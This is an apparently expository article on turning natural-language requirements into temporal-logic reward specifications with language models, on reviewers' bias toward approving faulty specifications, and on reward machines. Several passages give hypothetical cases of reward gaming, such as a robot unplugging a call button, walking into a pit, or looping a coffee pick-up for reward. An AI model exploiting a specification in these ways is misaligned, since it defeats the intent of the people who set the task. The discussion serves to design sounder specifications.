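Consistency is the share of pairs among the five attempts in which both formulas have the same form. If four formulas are identical and one is different, six of the ten pairs match, for a consistency of 0.6. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. For example, "Always (if request, then eventually grant)" and "there is never a request that stays ungranted forever" are equivalent but count as different.

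OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so these scores are out of date. Newcomb and Ochoa expected this and put more weight on the kinds of error than on the ranking. A stronger model doesn't always help. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, tested several of Alibaba's Qwen models on 500 requirements written by experts. Qwen3.7-Max got 89.0% right on the first attempt and the newer Qwen3.8-Max got 88.6%. Forty-three of the requirements lacked something the formula needed, such as a time limit. A translator that got every complete requirement right and all 43 others wrong would score 91.4%, so a better model had little left to gain.

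### The requirements that kept failing

Two of the 15 requirements account for about 40% of the wrong formulas. One allows a manual override except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only five of its 30 translations were right, and four of the six models never got it right. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula that means:

Always (if automatic mode is selected and EMCON is off and HERO is off, then the override is permitted at the next moment).

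In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. When EMCON is on, the "if" part is false, so the statement is true whether or not the override is permitted. The formula therefore accepts a trajectory in which EMCON is on and the override is permitted, which the requirement forbids. To exclude that case, the if-then must be reversed: "always (if the override is permitted, then EMCON is off and HERO is off)". The requirement arguably means both directions, since "allowed except" also implies that the override is permitted at other times.

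The other requirement is that only the user who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Eight of 30 translations were right. Many of the others covered only the talker or only the listeners. Permission is awkward to express in LTL, which can describe what happens along a trajectory but not what could have happened. The translator therefore has to invent a symbol for "may talk", such as "talking is enabled for user 2", and require it to be false for every user who didn't start the call.

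How hard a requirement looked was a poor predictor of whether the models would translate it correctly. One requirement that the researchers had rated as hard has the system keep retrying a failed setup until one of several stopping conditions occurs. All 30 translations of it were correct, and its wording follows the logical operators almost one for one. A simpler-looking requirement about checking a received message for errors had a pass@1 of only 0.67.

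The researchers also counted the types of error, and a formula could have several. The most common were leaving out part of the requirement (32), defining a symbol badly (29), accepting trajectories that break the requirement (23) and omitting a temporal operator (18). Badly defined symbols cause trouble later because someone has to write the labelling function for them. Some models defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as separate symbols, so the logic allows both to be true at once.

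### Until the door is closed

Some sentences have no single right formula. "The alarm sounds until the door is closed" could mean any of these:

1. Alarm until closed.
2. Always (if the door is open, the alarm sounds).
3. Always (the alarm sounds exactly when the door is open).

In each trajectory below, the door is open at the start and the alarm is sounding.

| Trajectory | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 |
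|---|---|---|---|
| The door never closes and the alarm never stops | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| The door closes for good and the alarm keeps sounding | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| The door closes, the alarm stops, and the door later reopens in silence | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Formula 1 requires the door to close at some point but sets no requirement after that. A reward for satisfying it would be the same whether the alarm stops or rings for a year after the door closes. Formula 2 applies every time the door opens but doesn't require the alarm to stop when the door closes.

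A translation can add a requirement that nobody noticed. *nl2spec* (2023) describes an interactive translation tool and uses the example of a sentence saying that two grants must never hold together until it is allowed. The tool translates this as "always ((not both grants) until allowed)", which the paper counts as correct. Because "until" is inside "always", it applies at every moment, so permission has to recur forever. If permission comes once and never again, the formula is false even if the two grants never hold together. The tool splits a sentence into fragments, shows the formula for each and lets the user correct them, which at least gives the user a chance to notice how the parts fit together.

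Ambiguity also makes accuracy figures hard to interpret. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. In one example of failure, the output "will be set" to one of four computations when a certain mode is valid. GPT-4o's formula required this immediately, while the reference formula allowed any delay. Both readings seem defensible from the sentence alone. The benchmark used in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator can be right on all of them.

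The examples in a prompt can settle an ambiguity without anyone noticing. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds similar solved examples to the prompt before a small language model translates a requirement. In "whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the first part can mean that at least one of a and b is false or that both are. The model chose "at least one" when the example library held a near-copy of the sentence with that reading, and "both" when the researchers removed the near-copy. When they changed the formula stored with the example, the translation changed with it.

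### Checks that need only the formulas

The simplest check is syntax. "Always (if request, then eventually)" isn't a formula, because nothing follows "eventually". Large models seldom make syntax errors, and Newcomb and Ochoa counted only two. Small models often make them, and Mistral-7B, used alone, wrote valid LTL for only 10% of Andresel and colleagues' 70 test requirements. LTLGuard is meant for models of this size, which a company can run on its own machines without sending confidential requirements elsewhere. As the model writes, the tool blocks any text that the grammar doesn't allow. If a formula still fails to parse, the tool returns the error message to the model, which writes the formula again.

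With the best combination of components for each model, LTLGuard raised the share of correct translations from 68.5% to 78.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest of four models, and from 7.1% to 40.0% for Mistral-7B. Most of the gain came from the solved examples. With the grammar included in the prompt and enforced as the model wrote, Qwen2.5-14B got 50.0% right. Adding the examples raised this to 75.7%, while adding the error messages instead raised it only to 52.8%. The examples helped most when they resembled the test sentences. On 36 hard sentences from *nl2spec*, removing the examples that matched test sentences lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 50.0%.

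A valid formula can still be empty. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise this requirement: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the car's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One person wrote:

Eventually within 30 seconds (if speed > 100, then speed > 100 for the next 20 seconds).

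Every possible drive satisfies this formula. If the speed is ever 100 or less during the first 30 seconds, as it is for a parked car, the "if" part is false at that moment and the formula is true. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the formula is true at the start. It should have used "and" instead of "if … then". A program can find such mistakes by testing whether any trajectory makes the formula false, and it can also test whether any trajectory makes it true.

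A formula may also contain a redundant part. Dokhanchi and colleagues give the example "eventually within 10 seconds (speed > 100, or eventually within 10 seconds speed > 80)". Any car above 100 is also above 80, so deleting "speed > 100" doesn't change the meaning. Their program finds redundant parts by replacing each part in turn with "false" and testing whether the meaning stays the same. A redundant part usually indicates a misunderstanding, perhaps a wrong number.

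"Always (if request, then eventually grant)" passes that test, but a system that never receives a request satisfies it vacuously, without granting anything. Whether requests occur depends on the system, so the check needs a model of the system or some recorded trajectories. This matters for a reward function if the policy can affect the requests. For example, a hospital robot rewarded for answering every call could satisfy the formula by unplugging the call button.

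Consistency checking puts all the formulas together and asks whether any trajectory satisfies them all. Andresel and colleagues used three requirements:

- Every request must be granted.
- Requests will not be granted.
- Some request will be made.

No trajectory satisfies all three requirements, and the solver returns the smallest conflicting group it can find. The first two don't conflict on their own, because a trajectory with no requests satisfies both.

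The researchers then reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", and the model translated it as "no request is ever made". The solver still reported a conflict, but now between the second and third requirements. Anyone who read the explanation would find the translation error, but without the third requirement the mistranslation would have passed the check. When the second requirement was worded as "requests are never granted", one version of the tool wrote all three formulas correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and", which made the conflict disappear.

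### Start and emergency pressed together

A consistent set of requirements can still be impossible to carry out. Requirements are consistent if at least one trajectory satisfies all of them, but that trajectory may depend on the actions of people and machines that the controller can't control. A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. More exactly, the system must start in a state from which, for every possible input, some response satisfies the requirements and leads to another state with the same property.

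NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, includes this check. Its users write in FRETish, a restricted English with a fixed order of fields: the mode in which the requirement applies, the condition that triggers it, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. The latest version also has a field for probability, according to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026). Each FRETish sentence has one exact meaning, and FRET builds the sentence's formula from a template. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of these templates on example trajectories with known answers.

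This removes the language model's guesswork, but someone who knows the rules of FRETish still has to translate ordinary English into it. In an example from a NASA tutorial, an autopilot must change state "when" the sensor data is good. This could mean at every moment the data is good or only when it becomes good, and FRET uses the second meaning. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so "the mixer shall close the valve" allows the valve to close an hour later.

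*From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) checked 12 requirements for a machine that mixes liquids. One requires the controller to open valve 0 immediately when someone presses the start button and the liquid is still low. Another requires it to close valve 0 immediately when someone presses the emergency button. The two requirements are consistent because the controller can meet both if nobody presses the two buttons at once. They aren't realizable because somebody might press both while the liquid is low, and the controller can't open and close the valve at the same time.

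The same check found conflicts in requirements for an infusion pump and an autopilot. In a flight-control system, it found a requirement that no controller can guarantee because it mentioned only inputs. The check can be slow. One algorithm failed to finish checking nine flight-control requirements in 12 hours, but it took about 16 seconds after the researchers split them into 79 smaller ones and checked unrelated groups separately.

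Training doesn't require a realizable specification, since it can still search for the policy most likely to satisfy it. But if both of the mixer's buttons are pressed, the specification fails regardless of what the controller does afterwards. A reward based only on the probability of success would then be the same whether the controller closed the valve or left it open through the emergency.

### When translations agree

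Another way to look for errors is to translate the same sentence several times and test whether the formulas are equivalent. Without LTLGuard's aids, Qwen2.5-14B correctly translated some sentences of the form "every message is eventually delivered" as "always (if message, then eventually delivered)". It translated others as "always eventually delivered", which requires deliveries to continue forever. A solver can find a trajectory on which two such formulas differ, such as one with no messages and no deliveries, and a person can then decide whether that trajectory should satisfy the requirement.

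Disagreement between repeated translations of an instruction is a good warning of error, but agreement is weaker evidence of correctness. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate each instruction five times into STL, a temporal logic with numbers and time limits. The translations were wrong in 77.8% of cases where the attempts disagreed and 37.5% where they agreed, although the conflicting reference formulas probably account for some of the errors where they agreed.

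Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a translation is right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right three times in four, and each error is a random choice among ten wrong formulas. They agree on the right formula in 56% of cases and on the same wrong one in about 0.6%, so a formula they agree on is right about 99% of the time. Now suppose each model is wrong five times in six, as with the override requirement, and always in the same way. They agree on the right formula in 1 case out of 36 and on the wrong one in 25 out of 36, so a formula they agree on is wrong 25 times out of 26.

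Models from different companies reversed the if-then in the override, though the models' errors weren't all identical. Using a second company's model therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Models that judge translations can share errors too. Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge rates a wrong formula as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing would give 0.5. Their best single judge scored 0.635 on STL, and averaging three ways of judging raised this only to 0.656.

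### Back into English

Translating the formula back into English lets someone who can't read logic compare it with what they meant. Ye and Yin built a tool that does this. Given the requirement that a blind must remain closed for the next five minutes, a small model wrote "eventually within 300 seconds, closed". The tool translated this as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objected, and the model replaced "eventually" with "always".

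With up to ten rounds of such corrections, Qwen3.8-Max went from 88.6% to 99.2%. A language model stood in for the user in this test, but experts who examined 634 accepted formulas found only five wrong. In a separate comparison, Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% with specific corrections and 89.9% when it was told only that its formula was wrong. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, barely improved. In 280 sessions with real users, users accepted a formula from the four strongest models in at least 92.5% of cases, though acceptance doesn't prove that the formula was right.

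The English version has to be more exact than the original sentence. Translated word for word, "alarm until closed" becomes "the alarm sounds until the door is closed", which the user will approve under any of the three readings. "The door closes at some moment, and the alarm sounds at every moment before that" would reveal the difference. The error in the override formula is harder to catch because "Whenever neither condition applies, the override is permitted" sounds much like the requirement. The reader has to notice that it doesn't limit the override when one of the conditions does apply.

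Wang and colleagues combined back-translation with repeated translation to decide which formulas to accept automatically. They let the system accept wrong formulas for at most 10% of all instructions. To stay within that limit, it accepted only 34.7% of GPT-5.2's STL translations and none of the LTL translations. Up to 29% of the accepted STL translations could still be wrong.

### Swapping the goal and the pit

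The specification for the pit grid is "eventually goal, and always not pit". Swapping the two symbols gives "eventually pit, and always not goal". The new formula is well-formed, some trajectories satisfy it and others don't, no part of it is redundant, and a controller can satisfy it by walking into a pit. The mechanical checks cannot detect the error because they treat "goal" and "pit" as names without meaning. Other requirements might contradict the swapped formula, but only if someone had written them down and translated them correctly.

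The mixer has a less obvious error of this kind. Adding "unless the emergency button is pressed" to the start requirement would resolve the conflict and make the 12 requirements realizable. But in FRETish the emergency requirement is "when emergency button the liquid mixer shall immediately satisfy ! valve 0", where the exclamation mark means "not". In FRET, "when" applies only at the moment the button goes down, and "immediately" covers only that moment. A controller can therefore satisfy the formula by closing the valve for one time step and reopening it while the button is still held down. The original English requirement was that the controller "shall close valve 0", and its writer presumably wanted the valve to stay closed.

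FRET has a simulator in which a user can change the signals moment by moment and see whether the requirement holds. A user who held the emergency button down and reopened the valve would see that the requirement still held, but they would have to think of trying it.

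## Sixty-two people asked whether a formal specification is safe

Every check on a translated formula ends with a person reading the formula, or a restatement of it, and deciding whether to approve it or send it back. Many researchers assume that people can do this well. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviews 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, transparent or explainable. None included an experiment in which anyone but the paper's own authors tried to interpret a specification.

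Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran such an experiment with 62 adults. They recruited members of the public from an MIT volunteer pool and wrote to formal-methods research groups to find experts. Participants earned $5 for finishing and about 67 cents for each right answer, with $25 more for the best score.

Each case showed a grid set up for a game of capture the flag, together with a specification in STL, the temporal logic with numbers and time limits. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and carries it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

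- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

This is close to asking whether a reward would be faithful. A reward for satisfying the formula is the same for every plan that satisfies it, so a single losing plan among them makes the reward unfaithful.

After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols each, and came in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with one condition per line and nested conditions indented, and a decision tree.

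On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

### One winning plan is easy to find

Participants usually judged the valid specifications correctly but misjudged the ones that allowed a loss. Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations, was 0.82 for the valid specifications and −1.12 for the others. Both differences are large by the usual convention, which sets the threshold at a magnitude of 0.8.

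Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose blue's home is at the left end of row 1, the flag is at the right end, and a red player stands in the middle of row 2. The specification requires blue to reach the flag within 15 steps, be at home at step 30, and stay out of row 2 for the first 10 steps. This specification is not valid, because it allows blue to walk home along row 2 after step 10 and run into the red player. But blue can also satisfy it and win by walking along row 1 and back, and someone who finds that plan first might stop there and answer "valid".

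The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English version and several said that it helped to have the symbols spelled out. The English version kept the structure of the formula, so readers still had to think through every plan. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex specifications. The longest specification had 49 symbols, so these results are weak evidence about the specification of a real robot.

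### What a wrong approval costs

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 specifications, half of them faulty, and each judges 80 correctly. The lenient reviewer approves all 50 sound specifications and 20 of the faulty ones. The strict reviewer approves 30 of the sound ones and none of the faulty ones. They are equally accurate, but 20 of the lenient reviewer's 70 approvals are mistakes, while the strict reviewer's only mistakes are sending 20 sound specifications back for another look.

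A wrong rejection usually gets corrected, because somebody has to work on the specification again. After a wrong approval, training searches for any behaviour that satisfies the formula, with no penalty for the losing plans. These may be easier to learn, as jumping into a pit was in Jueng's grid. A policy that learns one will still score perfectly on the reward, so the mistake won't show up in the score.

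A specification that no plan can satisfy does much less harm. A program can often detect the fault, and if policies are rewarded only for satisfying the formula, none will earn any reward. The participants were therefore weakest on the kind of fault that reviewers most need to catch.

### Thirteen people who knew formal methods

Participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods from 1 to 5. Siu and colleagues lowered some of the ratings after reading the explanations, since a few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. That left 13 people with a rating of 4 or 5. People with more familiarity tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores within the group of 13 varied widely. This group's distribution of answers among the three options did not differ significantly from that of the other participants.

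The group was very confident, and no less so on the questions they got wrong. The other 49 participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use (Cohen's d = 0.12). A team leader who rechecks only the approvals a reviewer felt unsure about would therefore miss most of the bad ones, especially those from the reviewers who seem best qualified.

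Thirteen people are too few to say much about experts, though. Many formal-methods researchers write specifications or build tools but rarely check a specification by hand against a particular situation. Siu and colleagues also cite Rick Vinter's earlier experiments on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience best predicted accurate reading. Someone who had reviewed robot specifications for ten years might do much better than anyone in this study.

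The study also differed from a real review in that participants were all new to the task, had only brief training, and saw only one game. A wrong answer cost them 67 cents, whereas an engineer who approves a dangerous robot may lose their job. Participants also didn't know how many specifications were faulty, while a working reviewer has some idea from past projects. These differences make 45% a poor estimate of how often professionals would be right. The bias towards approval is harder to attribute to the setting, because Vinter also found it among computer scientists trained in Z.

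### Formulas that people misread

The surveys by Greenman and colleagues, which supplied the error rates for writing LTL, began after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience that knew some LTL noticed. The team wanted to know which misunderstandings people shared, so they compared the formulas people wrote or read with what they seemed to mean by them. Three of the resulting pairs show how small the difference can be:

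| Formula written | Formula meant | Trajectory that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually (light on, then off forever) | Light off until (light on, then off forever) | The light flashes twice and then is off for good: the written formula accepts this, the intended one rejects it |
| Motor on until at destination | Motor on until (at destination and motor off) | The robot arrives and stays, with its motor running forever: the written formula accepts this, the intended one rejects it |
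| (Always on) until off | On until off | The light is on for two moments and then goes off: the written formula rejects this, the intended one accepts it |

The example of the light that flashes twice comes from the requirement "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". People who write the formula on the left assume that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on. It can refer to any time, so the last flash satisfies the formula no matter how many came before it. Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

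People make the motor error when reading "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a talk on these misconceptions, contrasts two English sentences. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't oblige the robot to leave the moment the battery is full, but "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops. In LTL, "until" never implies that the motor stops, just as "alarm until closed" allows the alarm to keep sounding after the door closes.

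In the last row, the extra "always" makes the formula too strict. If the light is "always on" at the first moment, it can never go off. (Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but by their own definitions a light that is off from the start does satisfy it.)

People made the most errors when writing formulas from English. They made about half as many when translating formulas into English, with errors in 23% and 24% of the students' answers and 15% of the researchers'. They did best when judging whether a single trajectory satisfied a given formula, where 82 of 728 answers, or about one in nine, showed a misconception.

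Siu and colleagues reanalysed those 728 answers and found a pattern similar to their own: people had more trouble recognising that a trajectory broke a formula than that it satisfied one. Overall accuracy was still far higher than in capture the flag, partly because the participants all knew some LTL and had two possible answers instead of three. The task was also much easier, because a single trajectory can be checked one step at a time, whereas the capture-the-flag question covers every trajectory that the specification allows.

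*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor based on practice with single examples. When a learner picks the wrong formula for a sentence, the tutor shows a trajectory that satisfies either the chosen formula or the right one, but not both. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common misconception was to assume an "always" that the formula didn't contain, as in the rule about staying still after an alarm. It accounted for 29% of the wrong answers.

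### Asking reviewers to build the examples

If people judge single trajectories well, working through some before they approve a specification might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this at the same laboratory with 55 people. In their slightly different game, the blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

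One group answered without having to justify their answers. The other two groups had to justify each answer by moving the blue player around the grid. They had to produce three trajectories that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program checked every trajectory and rejected any that broke the specification.

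| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, though the work took about twice as long. The overall accuracy of 65% can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers would give about 50%.

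The trajectories help explain why the exercise did so little. Without the program's check, 34% of them broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy, so many participants were reasoning from faulty examples. When the specification was invalid, wrong answers came with correctly built trajectories more often than right answers did. The participants who gave those wrong answers approved the specification even though they understood the formula well enough to find three winning plans that obeyed it.

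Three winning plans are very weak evidence that a specification is safe, because a player who can move in four directions or stay put has 5³⁰ possible sequences of moves over 30 steps, or about 10²¹. One losing plan is enough to show that it is unsafe, but the participant has to look for it. One participant did this by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged, then checking whether the specification would stop it. An optimiser would exploit a gap in the rules in roughly the same way if losing were easier. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to look for such cases, or testing people who already do this at work, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

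The approval bias didn't clearly reappear in this experiment, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. Having to produce evidence can't fully explain this, because one group didn't have to produce any. The new game, the smaller number of questions and the loss of the third answer might each have contributed. The bias is well supported, but its size probably depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

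### Letting a program choose the examples

A program can find informative trajectories much more reliably than a reviewer can. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool that never requires its user to read a formula. A language model turns the user's sentence into several candidate formulas, usually about four. PICK merges any that are equivalent, then computes trajectories that some candidates accept and others reject. The user says whether each trajectory should be allowed.

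For the light that must be on in exactly one state, PICK might show the user a trajectory in which the light flashes twice. The user only has to notice that it came on more than once. If the user rejects the trajectory, every candidate that accepts it gets a vote against it. PICK eliminates a candidate after two votes against it. To be chosen, a candidate also needs at least one vote in its favour, which it gets when the user accepts a trajectory that it also accepts. If no candidates remain, PICK reports this, which warns the user that the sentence was unclear, the model got it wrong or the user's own answers conflict.

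The threshold of two votes came from trials with regular expressions, which are formulas for patterns in text. When one vote was enough to remove a candidate, many users eliminated all of them. People still make mistakes on single examples, so a tool that relies on their answers has to tolerate some errors.

In controlled studies, users chose the right regular expression or access-control policy significantly more often with PICK than by inspecting the candidates themselves. For LTL, people with almost no knowledge of the logic did as well as people trained in it. The candidates in the LTL study were real answers from the misconception surveys, so the wrong ones were mistakes that people actually make. With three to nine candidates, the median user needed between 8 and 13 classifications, according to Prasad and colleagues' talk. That's little work for one requirement, but a system with 200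 requirements would need around 2,000 classifications.

Other recent proposals offer less evidence about reviewers. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a similar method, which finds a formula by asking for labels on trajectories, but its experiments use known target formulas and it leaves a study with people to future work. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a tool that asks the user about vague wording before it writes the formula. Three graduate students with STL experience rated whether its questions were correct and clear, but their ratings don't establish that users end up approving better formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa briefly suggest a program that draws a formula as a timeline so that non-experts can inspect it.

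Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choose, Don't Label* that people also often make errors when they label examples for a program, and propose multiple-choice questions instead. Siu and colleagues similarly suggested giving the reviewer several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer.

PICK could catch the swapped goal and pit that passed every mechanical check on the grid's formula. If the correct formula were among the candidates, PICK would display a run that ends in a pit, and the user would reject it. But PICK looks for differences between candidates, so it can miss a gap they all share. Suppose every candidate for the capture-the-flag specification keeps blue out of row 2 for only the first 10 steps. They would all accept the walk home past the red player, so that trajectory wouldn't distinguish them, and the user would see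 it only by luck.

Hurley and colleagues suggest a different way to choose examples that needs only one formula. STL can measure how narrowly a trajectory satisfies a specification, so a program could generate varied trajectories that only just satisfy it and show them to the reviewer. The researchers have not yet tested whether this helps.

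## An office errand written as a reward machine

Under the requirement "fetch coffee, bring it to the office and never step on a decoration", arriving at the office should earn a reward only if the robot already has coffee, so the reward has to depend on what happened earlier.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses this errand to introduce reward machines, which supply the memory. A reward machine is a short list of rules. After every step, it reads the labels that are then true, updates its memory and outputs a reward. The list is finite and exists before learning starts, so a program can go through every rule.

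### Six rules for one errand

The office is a 12-by-9 grid of cells, and the robot moves up, down, left or right. It picks up coffee by stepping onto a coffee-machine cell, delivers it by stepping onto the office cell, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Each of the labels "coffee", "office" and "decoration" is true when the robot is on a cell of that kind.

A reward machine of the simple type has four parts:

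- a finite set of machine states, some of which end the run;
- a start state u₀;
- a transition rule δᵤ(u, L), which gives the next machine state from the present one, u, and the set L of labels that are true;
- a reward rule δᵣ(u, L), which gives the reward for that step.

The errand needs two working states, Fetching and Delivering, and the run ends in Done or Failed. (Toro Icarte and colleagues draw both endings alike, but keeping them apart makes the machine easier to check.)

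| Machine state | Labels | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching (start) | decoration | Failed | 0 |
| Fetching | coffee, no decoration | Delivering | 0 |
| Fetching | neither coffee nor decoration | Fetching | 0 |
| Delivering | decoration | Failed | 0 |
| Delivering | office, no decoration | Done | 1 |
| Delivering | neither office nor decoration | Delivering | 0 |

Parac and colleagues trace a short run that starts one cell to the right of a coffee machine and two cells above the office. Here it is beside a run from the same cell that skips the coffee:

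| Run | Move | Labels | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With coffee | left | coffee | Delivering | 0 |
| | right | none | Delivering | 0 |
| | down | none | Delivering | 0 |
| | down | office | Done | 1 |
| Without coffee | down | none | Fetching | 0 |
| | down | office | Fetching | 0 |

Both runs end with the same move between the same two cells, but the reward for that move is 1 in the run with coffee and 0 in the run without it.

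### The same cell with and without coffee

Most learning algorithms assume that the reward for a step depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. To make this true again, Toro Icarte and colleagues redefine the state as a pair (s, u), where s is the robot's cell and u is the machine state. If action a takes the robot from s to s′ with probability p, then (s, u) changes to (s′, u′) with probability p, where u′ is the machine state that the transition rule gives for the labels of that move. The probability of reaching s′ with any other machine state is 0.

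This combination is the product of the environment and the machine. It has 108 × 2 = 216 pairs in which the errand is unfinished. A policy has the same expected return in the product as in the office with the machine running alongside, so ordinary algorithms work unchanged. Q-learning, for example, stores a value for each action in each pair instead of in each cell.

The product can also be solved exactly, as the pit grid was. With γ = 0.9, moving down from the cell just above the office is worth 1 in Delivering. In Fetching, the same move earns nothing, while going back for coffee and returning takes five moves and is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The best action in that cell therefore depends on whether the agent has coffee.

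The machine's memory is limited because it has a finite number of states. A reward machine can require three coffees by having a state for each number delivered so far. But it can't require as many coffees as people have ordered if there's no upper limit on orders.

### From a formula to a machine

Instead of writing the rules by hand, designers can write a formula in a version of LTL for finite runs, which suits training because training runs end, and have a program translate it into a finite-state machine. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the basic method, which turns the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it, then gives a reward of 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere.

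One standard way to build the automaton is to rewrite the formula after each step so that it states what remains to be satisfied. The errand starts as "eventually (coffee, and eventually office), and always not decoration":

- After a step with no labels, the whole formula remains.
- After coffee, "eventually office, and always not decoration" remains.
- After the office as well, "always not decoration" remains.
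- After a decoration, the remainder is "false", whatever else has happened.

Each different remainder becomes a machine state. If equivalent formulas count as one, there are finitely many remainders, so the process stops. In this example, it produces four states, which correspond to Fetching, Delivering, Done and Failed.

The result still differs slightly from the handwritten machine. In LTL, "eventually" includes the present moment, so if one cell had both a coffee machine and the office, the compiled machine would go straight from Fetching to Done. The handwritten machine would go to Delivering and wait for another visit to the office. To get that behaviour, the formula has to be "coffee, and from the next moment eventually office". In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) use this form for a robot that must go to a button and then to a cylinder without ever entering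 a blue region. They compile the formula with the program Spot and give a reward of 1 for the transition that completes the task.

When to give the reward also matters. If the run continues after delivery, Adalat and Belardinelli's basic recipe gives a reward of 1 at every step the machine spends in an accepting state. In a ten-step run, a robot that delivers at step 4 and breaks a decoration at step 10 earns 6, although its run violates the formula. A robot that delivers at step 9 and breaks nothing earns only 2. The rewards rank these two runs in the wrong order even though the automaton is correct.

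Toro Icarte and colleagues end the run at delivery, which solves this problem. But it also narrows the requirement, since the robot can now break decorations on its way home without affecting its reward. Someone has to decide whether the errand ends at the office.

If the errand has a deadline, the reward machine must track time as well as stages. For coffee due within five minutes, at one step per second, an ordinary reward machine needs about 300 copies of Delivering to record the time elapsed. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) instead translate an STL formula into an automaton with a clock, and give the learner the clock readings along with the machine states. They show that any policy that reaches the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee doesn't cover policies with lower returns, which may be the only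 ones available when outcomes are partly random. In simulations, their policies satisfied long specifications more often than policies trained directly on STL's score for how strongly a run satisfies a formula. The clock makes checking harder because it can take any value, so a checker has to group the readings into ranges instead of listing every case.

### Checking the rules one by one

Several kinds of fault show up in the rules themselves, without a model of the building.

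The machine may lack a rule for some combination of labels. Three labels can be true or false in eight combinations, so the two working states have 16 cases to cover. The full office grid has eight labels, counting mail and four marked places, which gives 256 combinations per state. A solver can check them by searching for a combination that makes every condition for a state false. This check should come before the software fills in defaults. In Parac and colleagues' encoding, for instance, the machine stays in its current state whenever no rule applies, which saves writing but makes a forgotten rule look like a deliberate choice to stay.

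Rules may also conflict. If the second rule said "coffee" instead of "coffee, no decoration", a cell labeled with both coffee and decoration would match both the first and second rules, which lead to different states. Code that applies the first matching rule would still run, but the result would depend on the order of the rules in the file.

A typing error can cut off part of the machine. If the coffee rule led back to Fetching, the robot could never reach Delivering or earn the reward of 1. A search forward from the start state reveals any states that can't be reached. A search backward from Done reveals the states from which success is impossible, and Failed should be the only one.

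Loops that pay repeatedly are harder to judge. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 for picking up coffee, and a rule that returns the machine to Fetching if the robot puts the cup down. The robot can then pick up and put down the same cup forever. If each cycle takes two steps, the loop is worth

0.1 / (1 − γ²),

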